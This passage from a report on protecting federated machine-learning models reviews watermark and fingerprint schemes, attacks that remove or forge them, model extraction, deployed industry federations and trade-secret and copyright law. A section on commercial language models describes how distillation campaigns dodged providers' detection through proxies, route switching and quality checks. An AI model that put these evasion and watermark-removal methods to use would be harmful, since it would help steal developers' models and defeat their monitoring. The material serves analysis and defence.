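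The mark is most useful in the layers the client holds, because a client that trains replacements for the server's layers still keeps the marked ones. The owner would need to read the outputs of the marked layers to check the mark.

### Fine-tuning and pruning

A thief may try to remove a mark by fine-tuning the model on their own data or by pruning it. The table summarises the tests.

| Method | After fine-tuning | After pruning |
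|---|---|---|
| WAFFLE | At least 96% of triggers correct after 100 passes by one client | Mark failed only once accuracy had dropped by more than 5 points |
| FedTracker | Fingerprint almost unchanged after 30 passes; triggers as low as about 60% with uneven data | 52–83% of triggers correct with half the weights outside normalisation layers removed |
| Decodable unique watermarks | Less than 1 point lost after 50 passes; tracing still perfect | Tracing still perfect with half the weights removed |
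| FedCIP | All bits correct after 50 rounds | At most 5% lost with up to half the weights removed |
| FLClear | Small changes over 30 rounds | Little change until more than 60% of weights were removed |

These results suggest that a client with little data cannot easily remove the mark from a model. Some of the attacks were mild, though. Yu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001, which changes the weights very slowly, and a determined thief would try a higher one.

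FedTracker's result of 52% is also closer to failure than it looks, because a mark with 100 triggers and ten labels fails below 47% by Tekgul and colleagues' standard. The result came from a federation with uneven data, and the pruning lowered the model's accuracy by only 2.6 points.

### Clients that work together

Tekgul and colleagues tested whether groups of clients could remove WAFFLE's mark by pooling their data. Fine-tuning removed the mark only when 50 of the 100 clients took part, and pruning required 40. A third attack, which tries to reconstruct the triggers and then trains the model to ignore them, required 40 clients on digit images but only 10 on CIFAR-10.

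"WAFFLE: Watermarking in Federated Learning" describes collusion between clients to remove the mark as unlikely, since they would have to show one another their private data. But it also reports that one client holding more than 10% of all the training data could remove the mark alone. A client with that large a share is rare in a federation of phones, but the average member of a ten-hospital consortium has 10% of the data, so WAFFLE offers much less protection there.

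Clients with distinct copies can also collude without sharing data, by averaging the weights of their copies. The averaged model will probably work well because the copies came from the same global model. Averaging two copies halves the change that each client's fingerprint made to the weights, and averaging twenty leaves a twentieth of it. Neither Shao and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues tested this, so their perfect tracing rates apply to clients who leak alone.

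### Copies made from ordinary answers

Extraction is a more serious threat to marks because the thief trains a new network, which does not inherit a pattern in the old weights. The new network may not learn the trigger answers either, since someone who copies an animal classifier with 25,000 ordinary photographs never queries it with noise images with red crosses.

Among the federated methods above, only the paper on decodable unique watermarks reports an extraction test. Yu and colleagues used the marked model to label images from another public collection, then trained a copy on those labels. In the copy, the triggers decoded correctly 98% of the time on digits, 66% on CIFAR-10 and 88% on CIFAR-100, and tracing remained perfect.

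However, the paper describes this step as retraining the victim model itself. An outsider who had only the model's answers would have to start with a different network. The results fit this description, because accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only 0.1 points at the same very low learning rate, which would hardly have trained a new network. The test therefore shows that the mark survives another form of fine-tuning, but not that it would appear in a copy made through an API. A new network's internal features would be arranged differently, so the secret decoder would probably not work on it.

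Clients can also use extraction to remove marks. A client can query its own copy of the model without limits, fees or monitoring, and train a clean network on the answers. Tekgul and colleagues dismiss this as impractical because it takes a lot of data and usually lowers accuracy by more than 5 points. That is not a safe assumption for a large hospital or bank. In Shafran and colleagues' experiment with a centrally trained model, a copy made with 25,000 suitable images was only 3.5 points less accurate than the original.

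Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues proposed entangled watermarks in 2020 to address this weakness. The owner trains the model to process the triggers with the same internal features as ordinary examples of the chosen class. A copy that learns the class from the model's ordinary answers is then more likely to learn the trigger response too, and removing that response is more likely to harm the copy's performance on ordinary examples.

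Entangling a mark with a class requires real examples of that class during training, which a federated server does not have. The clients could entangle the mark instead, but they would then know the triggers. None of the federated methods described here uses entanglement, so there is no good evidence yet that their marks would identify a copy made through queries.

### Rival claims to the same model

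A thief may claim that the model was theirs all along. If the mark is in the weights, the thief doesn't have to change the model to support this claim. They can make the weights appear to contain any message, including their own name, by choosing a suitable key for each bit. With weights of 0.3, −0.2 and 0.5, for example, the key (1, 0, 0) gives a positive total and (0, 1, 0) a negative one, so the thief can read either bit value from the same weights. Yang and colleagues prove that FedIPR is vulnerable to this attack.

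FedSOV, their alternative, fixes the keys in advance and ties the mark to digital signatures:

1. Each client creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key.
2. The server joins all the public keys and computes a hash of them, such as a string of 2,048 bits.
3. The clients train this string into the model's normalisation weights.
4. In a dispute, a verifier compares the bits in the suspect model with the hash and sends the claimant a random message. The claimant must sign the message with a private key that matches one of the public keys.

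Someone who watched an earlier check cannot sign a new message. The verifier must tolerate some wrong bits, because training and removal attacks can damage the mark, but too much tolerance would let a thief search for keys with a similar hash. Yang and colleagues calculate that requiring at least 82.1% of the 2,048 bits to be correct keeps the chance of such a forgery below 2⁻¹²⁸.

The mark stays the same length however many clients join, and in tests more than 99% of its bits remained readable as the federation grew. The tests covered image classifiers and a small language model, and accuracy fell by less than 2 points. Because every client has a valid private key, the method cannot identify which client leaked the model.

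A signature proves who holds a key, but not who trained the model first. The positions of FedSOV's mark are public, so a thief could try to overwrite it with a hash of their own keys. The owners would then need evidence that their mark came first. Tekgul and colleagues recommend registering the mark in a time-stamped public record before training, along with details of the model's design that no client has yet seen.

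Checking a mark can also reveal it, and anyone who sees the triggers can train a copy to ignore them. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof could let an owner show that a model matches a registered secret mark without revealing the mark. Registration would still be needed, because a thief could produce an equally valid proof for a mark invented later.

### Finding and questioning a suspect

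The owner must find a suspect before running any of these checks. A bank that quietly uses a leaked model on its own computers may never attract attention, and a mark does not prevent that use.

A thief who sells predictions can also try to recognise the owner's triggers and withhold the expected answers. Tekgul and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with one dishonest client. When all clients had similar data, the dishonest client's filter caught 64% of the triggers and wrongly flagged only 0.8% of ordinary images. At most 36 of the 100 triggers would then get the expected answer, fewer than the 47 needed for a match. When the clients' data differed, the filter wrongly flagged 53% of ordinary images, which would make the service useless to customers.

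Even a perfect match identifies only the client's copy, not the person who leaked it. An intruder may have stolen the copy from the client's computer. The server also creates every fingerprinted copy, so a dishonest operator could leak client 7's version and blame client 7. Shao and colleagues rule this out by assuming an honest server, but a consortium of rivals might want an independent party to create the copies and keep the records.

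## Deployed federations, reported copying and the law

Most federations whose operators have described them publicly give participants the weights of the finished model. The operators write much more about protecting the training data than about stopping a participant from copying the model. That may be sensible for a consortium whose members own the model together, but it is riskier when one company has paid for most of the model.

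### Drug companies that share a model

Ten drug companies took part in MELLODDY, a three-year European project that trained models to predict how small molecules behave in laboratory tests. In *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022), Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues explain that each company had its own confidential list of tests, so the researchers divided the network in two. All ten companies trained and received the "trunk", which turns a molecule's structure into a list of features. Each company kept a private "head", which turns those features into predictions for its own tests.

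Owkin, the company that ran the server, could not read the trunk because the drug companies added to their updates a secret mask that only they could remove. An outside firm audited the platform, and at least three of the drug companies had to review every later change to the code.

These measures kept the model from the server but not from the ten companies. Oldenhof and colleagues list the model among the four assets at risk and name extraction as a possible attack, but they analyze only membership inference, which tests whether a particular compound was in the training data. They reason that if this basic attack fails, more ambitious ones would probably fail too. That makes sense for attacks that recover training data, but not for extraction, because a company that holds the trunk can copy it whether or not the trunk reveals anyone's compounds.

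They also assume that every company follows the protocol, because a saboteur would end up with a worse model too. Zhang and Ye's colluding clients avoided this by training private models alongside their decoys, although MELLODDY's audited code would have made that difficult.

A leaked trunk would probably be worth more to an outsider than to a member. The federated models were typically only 4% better than a company's own at classifying molecules as active or inactive, and 2% better at estimating how active they were. A start-up without decades of test results could gain much more. It would still need some results to train a head, just as the client in the split-learning experiments needed some data to train replacements for the server's layers.

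A newer consortium, the AI Structural Biology Network, has nine drug companies as members. Five of them jointly fine-tuned OpenFold3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules attached to them. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes the training, which ran on NVIDIA FLARE and used 16 graphics processors at each company for almost a month. The companies wanted a copy of the fine-tuned model to test against their own models.

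Apheris supplies the network's technology and organises its contracts. According to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, members who take part in a project receive the resulting model and own its weights. A contract separates what each company brought to the project from what the project produced. Apheris also tests the trained models with attacks, but the aim is to confirm that nobody can recover the members' data from them.

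OpenFold3's original weights are public under a permissive licence, according to a March 2026 announcement on Business Wire, so stealing the federated version would be worth only its improvement over public models, not the full cost of building a structure-prediction model. On 1,056 private structures that the companies had held back for testing, the federated version beat the best public model by 10 or 11 percentage points on two measures of accuracy.

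Medical federations can be even more open. In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (2022), 71 sites trained a model to outline brain tumours. They started from a public model, and the server sent the combined model back to every site after each round.

### Lilly's models in its partners' cloud

In TuneLab, a single company, Eli Lilly, has a large investment to protect. Lilly launched the platform to give biotechnology firms access to drug-discovery models trained on its research data. It said in *Lilly launches TuneLab platform to give biotechnology companies access* (2025) that the data had cost more than $1 billion to obtain. In return for access, the firms help retrain the models on their own data.

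Accounts of where the models run differ. Buntz (2025), in *Lilly launches TuneLab, sharing AI drug-discovery models with biotechs*, reported Lilly as saying that the firms run the models locally on their own infrastructure. If so, a firm might be able to save the weights unless the software prevented it. A later version keeps the models in a cloud managed by a supplier. Revvity Signals' *TuneLab-at-Revvity Federated Learning Program* (2026) describes how this works:

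1. A firm's chemists use the models to choose which molecules to make. Each prediction costs "modeling tokens", and the number depends on how much computing the model needs.
2. The firm makes and tests the molecules.
3. The software retrains the models on the results inside the firm's section of the Revvity cloud.
4. The software sends the updated models, encrypted, to a "federation partner" that Lilly has chosen.
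5. The federation partner combines the updates, checks the new global model and returns it to each firm's section of the cloud.

Lilly must approve each firm, which then signs a model-sharing agreement. Revvity Signals lists security measures for the firms' molecules, predictions and test results, but none to stop a firm from exporting the weights, although the cloud software may prevent this. Tamarind Bio says that the second version of the platform runs each member's predictions in a separate private area.

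Even if a TuneLab firm cannot access the weights, it is both a client and a customer. No one has yet tested defences at the prediction interface against a participant with both roles. The firm has molecules of the kind the models were built for, and laboratory results for many of them. Revvity Signals requires small-molecule firms to contribute at least 1,000 results a year, which could be 200 molecules tested in five ways. A firm could buy predictions for many more molecules and train its own model on them. The token price and the risk of breaching the agreement would discourage this, but the price appears to be set to cover computing costs, not to make copying unprofitable.

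### Banks that train Swift's fraud model

Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, wants to train a fraud detector on many banks' transactions. In *Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech* (2024), Dave and Santhanagopalan describe a design in which Swift sends a copy of its model to each bank. A server in a trusted execution environment combines the banks' updates. The banks receive the improved weights and can use them on their own computers.

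The protected server can stop its operator from reading one bank's update, but a bank's employee could still copy the finished model because the design gives the bank the final weights. A stolen copy poses an unusual danger here, since a payment that a criminal had tested on it might get past every bank that relied on the model.

So far there has been little of value to steal. Swift (2025) reported testing federated learning with 13 banks and ten million artificial transactions. The shared model was twice as effective at finding known frauds as one trained on a single bank's data. Swift planned a second phase with real transactions, which would produce a more valuable model.

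Swift may be able to hide that model from the banks. According to an abstract NVIDIA (2025) published for a Swift talk, the artificial-data tests also covered fully homomorphic encryption and remote attestation. With such tools, a bank could train a model inside a locked virtual machine, as in NVIDIA's confidential design. But the abstract describes these tools as protecting data and privacy, and a fraud model that banks run locally must still be available on their computers after training.

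Other banks have limited the problem by choosing whom to work with. J.P. Morgan's *Project AIKYA* cites unsolved problems with federated learning among parties who do not trust each other. Its test used artificial data and a closed network of trusted participants.

### Models that anyone can unpack

Keyboard models are on far more devices than a consortium's models. Google's Gboard predicts words on the phone, so the phone needs the weights, even if it took no part in training. The protections Google has described for Gboard's training, such as secure aggregation and differential privacy, are meant to protect what people type. Some cars also hold a model's weights. VehicleVision describes a car's surroundings to blind passengers, and its maker says in another abstract in NVIDIA's programme that the system trains by federated learning and runs entirely inside thousands of vehicles.

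An attacker can copy a model that comes with an app without joining a federation. *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a review of attacks on models stored on devices, gives the example of an Android health app. The attacker downloads the app, unpacks it with a free tool and looks for the model file. If the developer encrypted the file, the attacker runs the app and copies the model from memory after the app has decrypted it. Running the model in a trusted execution environment prevents this copying, but the attacker can still try side channels, such as the traffic between protected and ordinary memory, or query the model.

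Nayan and colleagues describe a 2019 audit of 16,500 Google Play apps that found 211 models. Developers had obscured 39.2% of the models and encrypted 19.2%, so anyone could copy at least 41.6%, or about 88 models, as ordinary files. A later audit of three app stores found that between 34% and 76% of the models had no protection, depending on the store.

That later audit, *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), also recovered models from the memory of 66% of the apps that did use encryption or another defence. These figures are now at least five years old and do not measure how well developers protect the much larger language models that newer phones can run.

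The simple attacks are also easier for others to reproduce. Nayan and colleagues list 25 published attacks and reproduced eight. They reproduced three of the four that begin by unpacking an app, but only two of the 14 that rely on side channels or traffic inside the device, mostly because the code for the others was not public. This suggests the more elaborate attacks are harder to use than their papers imply, but an attacker who finds an unencrypted file does not need them.

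None of this depends on how the developer trained the model. The audits count models that someone could copy, and provide little evidence of how many people have copied them. For example, one model appeared in more than 80 apps, but many or all of those copies may have been legal, because developers often share free or licensed models.

### Copying commercial language models

The best evidence of copying outside the laboratory concerns language models that nobody has reported to be federated. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying the abilities of American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The agencies put the total at billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from millions of requests since late 2024. The targets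 included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

According to the agencies, the companies avoided detection by spreading requests among several cloud providers and resellers, including proxy services known as "transfer stations" that hide a customer's location. When a provider blocked one route, the software switched to another. The companies also checked the quality of the answers to see whether a provider was altering them. Canetti and Karchmer's method makes a similar check, using test questions whose answers the attacker already knows. Such checks are a problem for the agencies' advice to subtly change the answers sent to suspected copiers.

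In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, less than half of one 1,500-query window in Liu and colleagues' tests of monitors. Anthropic linked the accounts through network addresses and other technical details, so a provider does not have to judge each account separately. The same month, Google's threat intelligence group reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make Gemini reveal its reasoning.

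How much the Chinese companies gained is less certain. The agencies infer from the scale of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy. But DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and even 10 billion tokens of copied answers would be less than 0.1% of that. A small number of good examples late in training can improve a model far out of proportion to their number, so the agencies could still be right. Settling the question would require training the same model with and without the copied answers.

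Some details in the agencies' account are also inconsistent. They say DeepSeek used several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but the models they list include GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek released the first version of R1 in January 2025, so those two models could only have helped with later versions. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. These mistakes do not undermine the main accusation, which Anthropic's account supports for three of the six companies.

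The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate and useful research technique. They object that these companies used it on a very large scale and in breach of the developers' terms of use. They also say it made developing an advanced model much faster and cheaper.

These campaigns show that well-funded companies will make millions of queries to copy skills they want. But neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how often the new models gave the same answers as the originals, so the campaigns are not evidence that anyone produced a faithful copy of Claude or GPT. Competitors could use the same method against a federation that sells predictions to the public. TuneLab is less exposed because Lilly knows and approves each customer, whereas the companies in these cases could hide behind thousands of accounts.

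### The lack of reported thefts from federations

None of the operators above reports that its federated model was stolen, and there appears to be no well-known case of such a theft. This is only weak evidence that federated models are safe. A client that saves a file leaves no trace on the server, and a drug company that used a leaked model to choose molecules would have no reason to reveal it. A consortium that discovered a leak might prefer to settle privately rather than tell its members' shareholders. There have also been few industrial federations with valuable models, and so few opportunities for theft.

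Providers discovered the distillation cases because they could see the queries and link the accounts. No comparable record exists of what participants do with weights on their own computers, so nobody can tell how often federated models are stolen, or whether they are stolen more or less often than other models.

### Whether a shared model is still a secret

Trade-secret law is probably the most useful protection for weights, because it does not require an author or registration. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and cannot readily obtain it by proper means, provided the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, sets a similar test.

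Whether a shared model is still a secret depends less on how many people receive it than on whether they have agreed to keep it confidential and whether the owner has made copying reasonably difficult. MELLODDY's ten companies had an audited system and a closed membership, so they could make a good case that the trunk was still secret. That case would be harder to make for an unencrypted model in a popular app.

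Both laws allow some reverse engineering. The American act does not count it as an "improper means" of obtaining a secret. The European directive lets someone study or test a product they lawfully possess, unless they have a valid legal duty not to obtain the secret that way. A phone user who unpacks an app may therefore have a defence that a consortium member bound by contract does not.

An American case suggests how courts might treat extraction through queries. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a company let the public request life-insurance quotes from its database, and the defendants used a program to collect more than 43 million of them. The Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit held in 2020 that public access to individual quotes did not rule out a trade-secret claim, and in 2024 it upheld a finding against the defendants. A model's owner could argue that 25,000 automated queries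 are also improper. But the *Compulife* defendants took part of the actual database, while an extracted model only imitates the original, and extraction looks less like theft when the customer pays for every answer.

Trade secret law also offers little help after a leak. Under the American act, the owner can sue the person who leaked the weights and anyone who used them while knowing, or having reason to know, how they were obtained. But if thousands of strangers download the model, it may no longer count as a trade secret.

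### Copyright in the weights

It is uncertain whether anyone owns copyright in a model's weights. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit held that a work needs a human author. People choose a model's design and training data, but an algorithm sets the weights. An American owner would have to persuade a court that the human choices make the weights a creative work.

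British law may be more favourable. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats the person who made the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author, although the government has consulted on abolishing the rule. In a federation, the author could be the company that runs the server or all the members who supplied data and computing. A court would also have to accept that the weights are a kind of work the act covers.

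Copyright would be more useful against a client that saves the model file than against an outsider who queries the model. In *SAS Institute v World Programming* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that copyright in a computer program does not cover what the program does, so a competitor may write a different program that does the same thing. If courts apply this rule to models, a copy trained on the original's answers would not infringe, because it has different weights.

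In 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court protected a model without relying on copyright. It ruled for the owner of the video app Douyin in a dispute over a filter that turns people into cartoon characters. A rival app's model had almost the same structure and parameters as Douyin's, and the court treated this as unfair competition. Such a claim may be promising in China when someone copies a model's weights directly, but it is less clear that it would succeed against a copy with new weights.

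### What the participants have agreed

Owners depend heavily on contracts because their other rights are so uncertain. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models to build competitors, and the NSA, CISA and the FBI accuse the Chinese companies of breaching American developers' terms. But a contract normally binds only those who accept it. A company that buys answers from a transfer station may never have accepted the provider's terms, and the provider may have to sue an intermediary it cannot identify.

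A federation knows its participants and can have each one sign an agreement before it sends out any weights. The AI Structural Biology Network's contract settles who owns the model. An agreement also needs to cover what members may do with the model, including whether they can sell its predictions, train another model on them, or keep using the model after leaving. Oldenhof and colleagues considered a rule that companies could join or leave MELLODDY only in groups, so that the others could not work out whose data had gone. A consortium could also require a departing member to delete the model, but it would have trouble confirming the deletion.

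If the agreement doesn't cover licensing and the weights do have copyright, whether one co-owner can license them alone depends on the country. In the United States, a co-owner can normally give an outsider a non-exclusive licence without asking the others, as long as it shares the profits. In the United Kingdom, all the co-owners must agree. If a consortium of American and British hospitals left licensing out of its contract, one member might license the model to a competitor and have the right to do so in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.
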